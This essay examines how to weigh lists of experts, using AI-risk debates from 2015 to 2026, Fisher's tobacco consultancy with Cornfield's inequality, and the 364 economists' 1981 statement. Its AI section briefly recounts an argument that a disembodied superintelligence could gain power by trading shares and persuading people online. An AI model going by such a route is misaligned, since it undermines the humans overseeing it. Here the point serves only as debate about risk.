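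A commenter called Harald K raised another problem, which is that people who are optimistic about a field's prospects are more likely to enter it. He compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars. Alexander answered that he would accept this from anyone who didn't also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because otherwise "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter, Steve Johnson, replied that both groups could well be untrustworthy for different reasons. Johnson is right that wanting to trust somebody doesn't justify trusting either group. But Alexander was mainly objecting, fairly, to people who dismiss outsiders as ignorant and then dismiss insiders as biased, depending on who is speaking.

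The bias among insiders doesn't clearly favour one side either. People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to join the field, which would make the singularity more popular among researchers than it deserves to be. People who expect AI to end in disaster may stay away, and those who stay have salaries and grants to protect. The *Slate* article that Alexander discusses says LeCun and others were right to fear hype, because disappointed expectations often lead to harsh cuts in research budgets. On the other side, Alexander thanks people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute for helping with his list, and both organisations exist partly to get people to take the danger seriously.

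### A controversy Alexander did not see

After compiling his list, Alexander worried that two lists of luminaries would suggest a field split between believers and sceptics who think each other mad. He said this was not his impression.

As he read them, the sceptics argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that it would be idiotic to ban AI research. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. In his account, both sides thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic, but the believers emphasised the first point and the sceptics the second.

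His best evidence is what two supposed sceptics said when interviewers let them speak at greater length. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but said we should still think about it and set up ethics panels, as biologists had done before genetic engineering became widespread. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had been featured under headlines saying that AI would not kill us, but in a longer interview with the American broadcaster NPR, he said the stakes were high enough to justify work on the problem even if the chance of such a scenario was small.

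Alexander probably makes the two sides sound closer than they were. Two people can agree that a few researchers should study a danger even if one puts its probability at one in a million and the other at one in three, but they will disagree when somebody asks for more money. He partly admits this when he mentions "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly to act. A survey of AI researchers, discussed in a later Slate Star Codex post, also found that many accepted the basic argument for the risk but very few ranked it among the field's most important problems.

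In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) summarised Alexander's post for the Future of Life Institute two days after it appeared. She repeated his criteria and the similarities between the two sides, and concluded that AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good. Alexander's evidence doesn't support so general a conclusion, because he had shown only that some researchers on each side said this.

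### Torvalds joins the sceptics

Linus Torvalds is probably the closest real counterpart to Ruth's programmer. He created Linux, the kernel at the core of a widely used family of operating systems, and Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. In the summer of 2015, readers of the technology news site Slashdot sent him questions, mostly about operating systems, and the site printed his answers in *Interviews*. One reader wrote that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, Google's Larry Page and Kurzweil thought AI would be a great gift to mankind, while Musk and the programmer Bill Joy feared it, and asked where Torvalds stood.

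He said he saw nothing to fear. He expected AI to come, almost certainly through something like recurrent neural networks, which take in data one step at a time and carry a kind of memory forward. Because such systems learn from examples, nobody would fully understand their decisions, and they wouldn't be reliable like ordinary software, which would make them hard to turn into products. He therefore expected fancier versions of narrow tools, such as language recognition, rather than anything like a human, and he didn't think anyone would have an existential crisis because their dishwasher had started discussing Sartre.

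He said the singularity was science fiction, "and not very good SciFi at that". He objected to the idea of unending exponential growth. Progress can look exponential for decades, as it did with computer chips, and still be the start of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

Reporters made this sound more like a quarrel between celebrities. Gizmodo wrote that Torvalds called the fears of Hawking and others idiotic, but he never used that word, and the question hadn't mentioned Hawking. Silicon UK's *Linux Founder* set him against Musk, Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and its headline applied "bad sci-fi", which he had said about the singularity, to the fear of human extinction. Someone can dismiss runaway growth as fantasy and still worry about a machine that is merely much cleverer than we are.

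The reader named Minsky as an optimist, but Alexander had ended his post with a note to look into possibly adding Minsky to his own list, as someone who took superintelligence seriously. Minsky could have been both, as Moravec was.

### Whose expertise is relevant?

Naam thought that Gates, Hawking and Musk were speaking outside their field. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called this "epistemic trespassing" in a 2019 paper of that title. A trespasser is an expert in one field who judges a question in another without the evidence or skills it requires. Ballantyne thinks trespassers should usually be much less confident. He also discusses hybrid questions, which require evidence and skills from more than one field to answer well.

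Jamie Carlin Watson objected in *Epistemic Neighbors* (2022) that experts are justified in crossing these boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows. This seems right at least where two fields use the same methods. A statistician who finds a mistake in a medical trial is not trespassing in any objectionable way. How far outside their own field someone must go before the charge of trespassing is fair is harder to say.

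Whether future AI could escape human control is clearly a hybrid question. We would want to know at least four things:

- how present AI systems work and where they fail;
- how quickly they will improve;
- what a system much more capable than people would try to do;
- whether companies and governments would keep such a system in check.

Ng and LeCun were among the best people in the world to ask about the first. On the second, researchers know which problems are stuck and which are moving, but building a system and forecasting a technology are different skills. A programmer often discovers a mistake within minutes, when the program crashes, while someone who forecasts the next thirty years may retire before anyone can check the forecast. McAllester recalls John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, saying that when people asked him when human-level AI would arrive, he told them between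 five and five hundred years. Russell likes to mention the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who confidently declared that nobody would ever extract atomic energy in a practical way. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But Russell chose that example, and people rarely retell stories of experts who were right to dismiss something.

The third and fourth parts don't belong to any single discipline, and most AI researchers in 2015 had no particular reason to study them. Russell and Omohundro had thought about the third for years, so they are more relevant than LeCun on that part. But choosing the experts who had studied the question most would have favoured those worried about AI risk, for the same reason that interviewing only programmers who have published on it would. Grace (2017) reports asking machine learning researchers the reverse question, how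 far they thought people's concerns came from misunderstanding their field.

Applying the test evenly removes names from both sides. Hawking, Musk and Torvalds all had little to offer on the first part. Torvalds had worked for a chip company and knew more about hardware than the other two, which gives some weight to his remark about S-curves. But when another reader asked him to compare processors, he began by saying "I'm no CPU architect, I just play one on TV", and he gave no such warning with his answer about AI, although that answer needed one more.

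### Cegłowski's talk and MIRI's reply

The next exchange began when Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who was also outside his field, gave a talk arguing against the fear of superintelligence, and in particular against the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for it. In 2017, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* paraphrased 22 of his arguments and answered each one. It praised him for setting out Bostrom's argument well and never suggested that a web developer shouldn't discuss the subject.

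Eleven of the 22 are what the reply calls inside-view arguments, which concern AI itself. Stephen Hawking, for instance, is far cleverer than a cat but would have trouble getting one into a carrier, so a superintelligence without a body might have equally little power over us. The reply answers that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, hire people and persuade them, and that people are much easier to influence by talking than cats are. You don't need to know who wrote either argument to form an opinion about them. (The cat might work better as an argument against trying to control a superintelligence.)

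The other eleven are outside-view arguments, which judge an idea by what it resembles and what happens to people who believe it. In the reply's paraphrase, people who take superintelligence seriously end up with something like a religion and a hero complex, and become more likely to manipulate people and seize power. Cegłowski made much the same argument as the people who told Alexander that only crackpots worried about AI, though in more detail. People have predicted many times that the world was about to be transformed, and most of them were wrong.

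The reply accepts that an idea's crankish look is some evidence against it, but says this matters little once you have heard the arguments, since argument "screens off" authority. It gives the example of nuclear safety, where nobody would set the research budget by how impressed they were with Szilard's temperament. It adds that even if we insist on surface appearances, "those look pretty good", and names ten researchers in a footnote.

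Five of the ten were already on Alexander's list: Russell, Legg, Davison, McAllester and Schmidhuber. The others are Francesca Rossi of IBM, Bart Selman of Cornell University, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, and Horvitz, whom the headlines had cited as a sceptic. Because the same person can be cited on either side, quoting people is safer than counting them. Alexander quoted everyone he named, so a reader could see that Moravec wasn't afraid. The footnote quotes nobody and doesn't specify exactly what the ten believe.

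The footnote is a fair enough answer to the suggestion that only odd people worry about AI. But the reply also proposes a test for arguments, that a useful one should work better when its conclusion is true than when it is false, which is the idea of a likelihood ratio. The reply uses this test against outside-view arguments, because people could have raised the same doubts about the plant scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives. The ten names do badly on the test for the same reason as Dan's five.

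Outside-view arguments deserve a little more credit than the reply gives them. Doubting every grand prediction will sometimes be a mistake, but if most such predictions are false, the doubt will usually be right. This can justify starting out sceptical, but you still have to look at the arguments to find out which predictions are the exceptions.

The end of the reply is more useful than the footnote. It asks both sides to look for cruxes, which are claims that would change someone's view of the whole question if they changed their mind about them, and offers five. One is that a system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another is that computing ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. If Cegłowski accepted the first and rejected the second, both sides would at least have known to examine the second next.

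### What Torvalds got right, and what he says now

Torvalds gave reasons for his opinion in 2015, so parts of his answer can be checked. He was right that AI would come through neural networks trained on examples, though most leading language models use the transformer, a design that replaced the recurrent networks he had in mind. He was also right that these systems would be unreliable and hard to understand, but unreliability limited their use much less than he expected. The best-known systems today are general-purpose language models, and a single model can write a program, translate a letter or discuss Sartre.

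He may well be right that no exponential goes on for ever, but he gives no reason to think that the S-curve will level off below human ability. Some of the people worried about AI agreed with him about limits. Legg said in the interview Alexander quotes that he didn't know about a singularity, and MIRI's reply says that better hardware and software "can only get you so far".

Linus Torvalds's later opinions changed quickly. It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* traces them from 2023. In October 2024 he called the AI industry 90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality, and guessed that real uses might appear in five years. By November 2025 he was fairly positive about letting AI write code, though only for beginners and for work that didn't matter. Soon afterwards he used a Google tool to write part of a hobby project. In May 2026 he estimated that the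 last two kernel versions contained about 20 percent more changes than earlier ones, and said the AI tools had become good enough for a lot of people, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*.

That July, when some kernel developers argued against using language models, Torvalds told them they could make their own version of Linux or walk away. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Reaffirms That Linux Is Not "Anti-AI"* prints the whole message. In it, he calls AI "clearly" a useful tool and adds that this may not have been so clear even a year earlier. Thubron writes in *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away* that AI seems to have become useful sooner than Torvalds predicted in 2024.

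Linus Torvalds still has complaints. In May he said that a flood of duplicate AI-generated reports had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable, according to TechRadar's *Linux founder Linus Torvalds says AI is a "gateway drug" into programming*. In October, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used to think AI was not very good at programming and now really likes using it, but that people need to be very careful with it in anything real and important.

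All of these remarks are about whether AI is useful and what trouble it causes software maintainers. In them he neither retracts nor repeats his 2015 view that there was nothing to fear. It would be a mistake to present him in 2026 as someone who now accepts the danger, or to quote "bad science fiction" as though he had said it recently, after looking at current systems.

His change of mind is some evidence of how well he forecasts AI. He underestimated how general the systems would become, and in 2024 he underestimated how soon they would be useful. Legg did better on some of this. In the interview Alexander quotes, Legg expected a boom in AI around 2020, followed by a decade of rapid progress. He also said that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s but that many people wouldn't accept that it had, so that forecast is very hard to prove wrong.

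Comparing Legg, the AI researcher, with the programmer is unfair to the programmer because Legg was selected twice. He comes from a list of people chosen for their opinions, and he is being picked from that list now that we know how the 2020s began. A fair comparison would score every prediction that the people on Naam's and Alexander's lists made before 2015.

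## R. A. Fisher and the tobacco companies' list of doubting scientists

Unlike Torvalds, who was outside his field when he gave his opinion of AI in 2015, the British statistician Ronald Fisher was well within his when he began to argue publicly in 1957 that nobody had shown smoking to cause lung cancer. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* describes him as one of the greatest scientists of the 20th century. He created much of modern statistics, including the theory of randomised experiments, and helped to found population genetics. Both fields were relevant because the dispute was about what a statistical association can prove and whether inherited differences could explain it. A single expert's opinion is strongest as evidence when hardly anyone else could have been cited instead. That is nearly true of Fisher, although doubters would also have welcomed the support of a famous surgeon.

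Two teams published the main early evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, asked hospital patients about their smoking and found that it was more common among those with lung cancer than among the others. Later methods of calculation put cigarette smokers' risk, compared with that of people who had never smoked, at about 14 times as high in the British study and nearly 7 times as high in the American one. Doll and Hill then followed British doctors for several years, recorded what they died of, and found the same pattern.

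Fisher accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated, but in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) he complained that Hill's colleagues at the Medical Research Council interpreted the association almost as though it demonstrated a cause. He knew that his opponents were serious scientists, and *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) begins by introducing Hill respectfully, with his credentials.

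### Fisher's objections

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups differ only by luck. Nobody could assign people to smoke for thirty years. Smokers had chosen to smoke, and might differ from non-smokers in ways that also affect their lungs. In a 1957 letter to the *British Medical Journal*, Fisher wrote that when an association is observed without an experiment, it is always possible that the supposed effect is really the cause, or that something else causes both.

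Fisher suggested that early cancer, or the chronic inflammation that precedes it, might lead people to smoke, which would be an example of reverse causation. He reasoned that people reach for a cigarette when something mildly irritates them, and that an inflammation too slight to notice might also prompt them to smoke. He compared taking away such a person's cigarettes to taking a blind man's white stick. He claimed only that nobody had ruled this out. It was the weaker of his suggestions, because most smokers start young, and the inflammation would have had to begin decades before the cancer.

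Fisher proposed the genotype, meaning a person's inherited genes, as the common cause. Some genes might make people both more inclined to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. To show that genes affect smoking, he cited data on male twins in Germany, in which 12 of 51 identical pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. Identical twins might copy each other, but he later added British pairs who had grown up apart and still tended to match. The twin data are decent evidence that genes influence smoking, but they are no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer, because Fisher had no information about cancer in the twins.

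Fisher's most awkward objection was about inhaling. If smoke causes cancer by touching the lung, people who inhale should be at greater risk, and Fisher (1959) says in *Inhaling* that it was natural to look there for powerful confirmation. Doll and Hill had looked, and according to the *British Medical Journal*'s editorial *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), their patients with lung cancer inhaled slightly less often than those without it. But Wynder and Graham thought that inhaling helped to explain why cigarettes seemed more dangerous than pipes.

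Fisher mockingly concluded that if smoking did cause lung cancer, doctors would have to recommend inhaling as a protection. The Spectator reported that he had turned defence into attack. *Lung cancer and smoking*, a reader's letter to the magazine, replied that the only figures the reader could find, from Doll and Hill's 1952 study of some 1,400 patients, seemed to show that inhaling made no difference. Even that result was a problem for the simple theory, which predicts that inhaling increases the risk. Patients may be poor judges of how deeply they inhale, and later studies mostly did find more lung cancer among inhalers, but in 1958 this was a real gap in the case against cigarettes.

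### Nine times the risk

In 1959, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues published a reply to Fisher and other critics. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of how American health officials reasoned about causes, says that Cornfield's group answered the critics in substantial detail. Their best-known argument concerns how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and cancer.

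Suppose that smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, but that smoking is harmless and a gene explains the whole difference. The case most favourable to this explanation is that nobody gets lung cancer without the gene. If 100 in every 1,000 non-smokers carry it and one in 100 carriers gets the disease, non-smokers have one case per 1,000 people. Smokers must have nine, which takes 900 carriers, so the gene has to be nine times as common among smokers. If 12 percent of non-smokers carried it, 108 percent of smokers would have to, which is impossible.

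If people without the gene sometimes get lung cancer too, the gene must be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The table assumes that 5 percent of non-smokers carry it.

| How much the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer | Share of smokers who must carry it |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 134% (impossible) |
| 20 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 53% |
| Nobody without it gets the disease | 45% |

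The general proof is short. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer for carriers and *b* the risk for everyone else. If smoking itself does nothing, the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is

*R* = [*p*₁*a* + (1 − *p*₁)*b*] / [*p*₀*a* + (1 − *p*₀)*b*].

Subtracting *R* from *p*₁/*p*₀ leaves *b*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) divided by a positive number. The result can't be negative if the gene is more common among smokers, so *p*₁/*p*₀ is at least *R*. The gene must also multiply a carrier's risk by at least *R*, because smokers' risk can't be higher than *a* and nonsmokers' risk can't be lower than *b*.

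Cornfield and his colleagues estimated that people who smoked more than two packs a day had at least 60 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain that difference, Fisher's gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among those smokers as among non-smokers, so at most one non-smoker in 60 could carry it. Cornfield's group noted that nobody had found any such characteristic despite a diligent search.

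The calculation leaves open the possibility that such a gene exists, and a weaker gene could still explain part of the ninefold difference. But after 1959, Fisher could no longer cast doubt on the whole association merely by naming an alternative, because the alternative also had to be strong enough. Identical twins later provided a fairly direct test, since they share whatever gene he had in mind. Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017) found that in Nordic pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the smoker had about five times the other's risk of lung cancer.

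Genes also change too slowly in a population to explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades. Fisher replied that smoking had recently increased mostly among women, while lung cancer was increasing mostly among men. One would expect that pattern if the disease takes decades to develop, and women's death rates from lung cancer did climb steeply later in the century.

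### Fisher's fee

Fisher was a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, which represented the British companies. Payment is a good reason to check an expert's claims more carefully, but most people who have written about Fisher don't think it explains his view. Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather, who wrote his obituary memoir for the Royal Society, thought that people who suspected his arguments because of the fee misjudged him. They attributed his interest to a dislike of puritanical campaigns and perhaps to the comfort he had always found in tobacco. Both had worked closely with him, so they were not neutral.

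In *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman reports that the historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was naive, unlike the cigarette executives, who had plenty of evidence that smoking caused cancer. Gelman suggests that Fisher's very conservative politics were one reason such a brilliant statistician could be so naive. These are all guesses about Fisher's motives, and they leave out how industries get their experts. A company can look for a scientist who already doubts and help him be heard, without changing anybody's mind. He may be perfectly sincere, but the company still selected him for his doubts.

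### When an argument replaces its author

Readers can judge Cornfield's algebra without settling what Fisher's motives were. Yudkowsky explains why in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener, Arthur, sensibly believes the geologist over the boy. Two other people then make surprising claims about physics and give their reasons, one in a detailed argument with references, the other with several leaps of faith. Arthur can now judge the reasons, so the speakers' reputations matter much less to him.

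The reasoning depends on how an expert's belief comes to be connected with the truth. If a claim is true, there will tend to be good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince competent experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. Once you have fully understood and weighed the arguments, you no longer need the sign. In symbols,

P(claim | arguments, expert's belief) = P(claim | arguments).

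Suppose your flatmate says there is no milk, and you believe him because he is usually right. If you then open the fridge and see a full bottle, his reliability hardly matters any more. But his word wouldn't make it useless to look in the fridge.

Yudkowsky admits that the equation never holds exactly in practice. An expert may know of counterevidence that the speaker left out, and judging whether one step supports the next may take thirty years' experience. He would still trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself. But he says that algebra outweighs authority, and he had found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books.

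Cornfield's inequality is algebra, and Fisher could have checked it in minutes. He seems never to have published an answer before he died in 1962. If he had rejected it without finding a mistake, his reputation would have been no reason for others to reject it. The right interpretation of the inhaling data was partly a matter of judgement, so his experience still gave his opinion some weight there.

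Most people, however, can't weigh most expert arguments, and an argument they can't weigh can't screen off the authority of the person making it. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Some esoteric statements use technical language she can't follow. Others, such as "smokers have nine times the risk", are clear, but she can't check them. Even if she accepts every premise of an argument, she may be unable to tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

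Goldman therefore distinguishes two ways a layperson can learn from an argument. In direct argumentative justification, she becomes justified in believing the conclusion because she is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support it. In indirect argumentative justification, she infers which expert knows more from how they answer each other, something Levy and Grundmann doubted she could do reliably. The philosopher John Hardwig had said that a layperson's trust in experts is blind because she lacks their reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can have her own reasons for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other.

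A careful reader in 1959 could have got unusually far by assessing the argument directly. Anyone comfortable with fractions can follow the inequality. She couldn't check the medical figures, but Fisher agreed with his opponents that there was an association, so she could accept that premise without choosing between them. She also couldn't search the medical literature for a factor strong enough to explain a ninefold difference, but Fisher had every reason to name one if he knew of one, and his silence is indirect evidence that he didn't.

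### The booklet of 1954

Few smokers read the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, where Cornfield and his colleagues published. Most Americans were far more likely to learn of the dispute from the tobacco companies' publicity, which began three years before Fisher's first letter. In January 1954, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) in a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (TIRC, 1954). It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans. The advertisement appealed to "distinguished authorities" and "numerous scientists" who questioned the statistics, but didn't name them.

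That spring the committee issued a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, quoting 36 scientists and doctors it had chosen because they doubted that smoking had been shown to cause lung cancer. According to Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*, as quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the booklet went to 176,800 American doctors, and another 15,000 copies went to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress.

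The list may not have misrepresented opinion in 1954, when many doctors and scientists resisted the idea that smoking caused lung cancer. A fair survey might have helped the companies. But 36 chosen names couldn't show how common doubt was, and the companies could have kept quoting the same statements however many other people changed their minds. By 1962, the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, was citing evidence that medical opinion had shifted significantly against smoking.

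*Merchants of Doubt* also mentions a poll, taken two years after the booklet, that found no noticeable alarm among the press or the public. The booklet wasn't solely responsible for this, since the companies' public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, also sent journalists more than 350,000 reprints of a magazine article called "Smoke Without Fear".

The committee's own people also had impressive credentials. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the American Cancer Society. Waldemar Kaempffert, a science writer at *The New York Times*, conceded that many readers would not expect an impartial investigation from experts paid by the industry, but he was reassured because Little was an eminent geneticist, "a type of scientist who has the courage to face facts". In 1963, a Philip Morris executive defended the committee to *The New Yorker* by saying that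 its members were eminent.

When the American Cancer Society reported in 1954 that cigarette smokers were dying at much higher rates, Little called the results preliminary. When the Surgeon General cited 18 studies in 1957, Little said that more research was needed, and the *Times* printed the two statements together. This is a serious difficulty for indirect justification, because a novice who only checks whether each side has replied will find that Little always had. But "more research is needed" can be said of any finding, strong or weak, so saying it shows no knowledge of the particular finding. Cornfield and his colleagues remarked that it would be a novel doctrine for science if nobody could assess the evidence until the last possible piece had arrived. A novice does better to ask whether a reply would make equal sense as a reply to some other study. Most of Little's statements would,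 but Fisher's point about inhaling would not.

Historians have usually described the TIRC as a public relations front. Forster, Bowden and colleagues partly disagree in *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*. They found that its reviews of published studies on tobacco and health between 1954 and 1964 were reasonably comprehensive, responsive and unbiased. Both descriptions can be true, because the TIRC could have reviewed the studies fairly and still been selective about what it sent to 176,800 doctors. If it did read everything, it knew what the booklet left out.

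### A committee that both sides could strike names from

By 1959, several groups of American health scientists had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1957, a study group with members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute had said this was established beyond reasonable doubt. The tobacco companies could dismiss such groups as having already made up their minds. When Terry set up a new committee in 1962, he tried to prevent that complaint through his choice of members.

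*Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) describes how the committee's members were chosen. Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber served on the committee, and Donald Shopland worked for it as a teenager. In July 1962, Terry met representatives of medical societies, health charities, federal agencies and the tobacco industry, including Little. They agreed that members should be experts in interpreting scientific evidence, that none should represent an organisation, and that nobody who had taken a strong public position on smoking, for or against, could serve. The last condition would have excluded both Fisher and Cornfield.

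The representatives put together a list of 155 scientists and physicians. Terry told them they could each eliminate a name "for whatever reason". Only five names came off, and Peter Hamill, the Public Health Service doctor who ran the selection, said the tobacco representatives hadn't asked to remove any.

Hamill then picked ten people from the remaining 150, replacing a few who declined, and Terry and President Kennedy approved them. Hamill wanted working competence, "not merely prestige", along with intelligence, independence and a willingness to do the reading. He also wanted at least one person the industry's research committee had recommended, and chose two.

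The ban on public positions also applied to the staff. Herman Kraybill, whom Terry had appointed executive director, told a hometown reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard". Hill and Knowlton circulated the remark to the tobacco companies' representatives, and Kraybill had to step down before the committee first met. Nobody replaced him, and Hamill took on the extra work. After nine months Hamill went on medical leave, exhausted and in pain from ruptured discs in his neck.

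David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School wrote to the White House that the rule would shut out the best scientists, because almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand. He called the selection a popularity contest. Members of the public had the opposite worry from the companies, and wrote to Terry that a committee partly nominated by the industry would protect it.

Rutstein was right about the drawback of excluding everyone who had taken a position. A scientist who has studied a question for years and found the answer fairly clear will often have said so. If smoking does cause cancer, the exclusion removes more people who believe it does than people who deny it, and leaves a group that knows less about the subject and is probably slower to reach that conclusion. The committee made up for some of the lost knowledge by reading. LeMaistre and colleagues say that the members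 and their staff went through some 7,000 studies in 13 months. They also say that the members had agreed to approve the final report without dissent.

In January 1964, they concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. The rule that Rutstein disliked makes this conclusion more convincing, because any bias it introduced was against finding that smoking causes cancer. Suppose such a cautious committee had a 60 percent chance of reaching this conclusion if it was true and a 2 percent chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio would then be 30 in favour of smoking causing cancer. If the committee had instead found the case unproven, the ratio would have been 98 divided by 40, or only about 2.5, in favour of smoking not causing cancer. The companies could then have cited a real committee instead of a booklet, but Rutstein could fairly have replied that Terry had left out the people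 who knew most.

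## The 364 economists and Margaret Thatcher's two

In March 1981, 364 economists from British universities publicly protested against the economic policy of Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government. Taking such a strong public position would have kept them off Terry's smoking committee. Thatcher's Chancellor of the Exchequer, Geoffrey Howe, had just presented a Budget that raised taxes by about £4 billion, or 2 percent of national income, in the middle of a recession.

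For 25 years after the Second World War, British governments based their budgets on demand management, as Needham and Hotson explain in *Expansionary Fiscal Contraction*. Under this approach, which derives from John Maynard Keynes, a government taxes less or spends more in a slump so that people keep buying and firms keep hiring. Howe was more worried about inflation, which had passed 20 percent in 1980, and about government borrowing, which was heading for more than 5 percent of national income when the target was 3 percent. He hoped that borrowing less would let interest rates fall. The government had also adopted monetarism, the view that inflation depends on how fast the money supply grows.

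Robert Neild and Frank Hahn, two Cambridge professors, first planned to send *The Times* a letter signed only by themselves, as Neild (2017) recalls in *a letter from 1981*. Instead, on 13 March, they sent a draft statement to one senior economist at each British university and asked for signatures within ten days. Booth (2006), in *Were 364 Economists All Wrong?*, reprints their covering letter, in which they wrote that "it is time we all spoke up". Only present and past university teachers and equivalent staff could sign, which made the list stricter than a petition open to anyone with a degree. The archived copy, *Statement circulated in British universities* (1981), records that Thatcher and Howe were sent the statement and that the press reported it on 30 March, though most later accounts call it a letter to *The Times*.

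It made four claims:

- (a) neither theory nor evidence supports the government's belief that reducing demand will control inflation permanently and so bring an automatic recovery;
- (b) the government's policies will deepen the depression, erode Britain's industrial base and threaten social and political stability;
- (c) there are alternatives;
- (d) the government should reject monetarism and urgently consider which alternative is most likely to bring a lasting recovery.

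NZPA's *Experts attack policy*, a news agency report, listed the signatories' credentials. They included 76 professors, five former chief economic advisers to the government, and the president and nine vice-presidents of the Royal Economic Society. The five advisers are the most informative of these, because Hahn and Neild said they were a majority of everyone who had held the post since the war. In so small a reference class, five names show that more than half agreed. (Hahn and Neild may, of course, have mentioned that post because so many of its holders had signed.)

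### How Thatcher came to name two

The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Obituary* of the economist Alan Walters tells the best-known story about the statement. Michael Foot, the Labour leader, waved the newspaper at Thatcher in Parliament and asked if she could name two economists who supported her. She named Walters and Patrick Minford, and in the car afterwards she told an aide she was glad Foot hadn't asked for three.

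Hansard, the official record of Parliament, confirms the names but not the other details of the story. It dates the exchange to 9 March 1982, nearly a year after the statement, and records that Foot asked her to name "any" economists who agreed with her. She said she could name many, and suggested starting with Walters and then Minford.

The punchline is much less well sourced. Booth's book and his *How 364 economists got it totally wrong* (2006) both attribute it to a civil servant, but the book warns that the story may be apocryphal, and the other introduces it with "it is said". None of these versions names the aide or the civil servant. The joke also understates Thatcher's support, since two other economists, Tim Congdon and Geoffrey Wood, publicly criticised the 364 in 1981.

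Thatcher's two names fully answered Foot, who had asked for any at all, but they didn't show that she could name many. Walters was a poor choice because he worked for her. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *1981 budget* describes him as being in close contact with her and pressing his monetary views before he left an American university to become her adviser. He had then helped to shape the Budget, so he was not an independent judge of it. Minford, a professor at Liverpool, was a better choice. He had defended the policy in *The Times* a week after the statement appeared.

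### When a second opinion adds nothing

Experts who agree because they have copied each other are worth less than experts who agree separately. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show how much less:

1. Suppose an expert, X, has an 80 percent chance of believing a claim if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. Her belief has a ratio of 4.
2. A second expert, Y, believes it too. To get the ratio for both, you multiply X's ratio by a second one, which is the chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true, divided by the chance that Y agrees with X if it is false.
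3. If Y is as good as X and their opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that nothing links them except the truth, the second ratio is also 80 divided by 20. The two beliefs together have a ratio of 16.
4. If Y blindly follows X, he is certain to agree with her either way. The second ratio is 100 divided by 100, or 1, and the total stays at 4.

In symbols, with H for the claim and X and Y for the two experts' believing it,

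P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

Y's agreement can be worthless even if he doesn't copy X every time. If he agrees with her 40 percent of the time whether or not she is right, the second ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Now suppose that Y copies X half the time and otherwise makes up his own mind, as accurately as she does. When X believes the claim, Y agrees 90 percent of the time if it is true (50 percent from copying, plus half of 80) and 60 percent of the time if it is false (50 plus half of 20). The second ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, and the combined ratio is 6.

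| How the other experts form their opinions | Ratio if two agree | Ratio if ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 16 | about 1 million |
| By copying the first expert half the time | 6 | about 154 |
| By always copying the first expert | 4 | 4 |

Four independent experts together have a ratio of 256, so they outweigh ten who mostly agree because half of them, on average, are copying. Goldman concludes that a novice can't simply side with the larger group. John Pollock suggested to him that we might presume experts are independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

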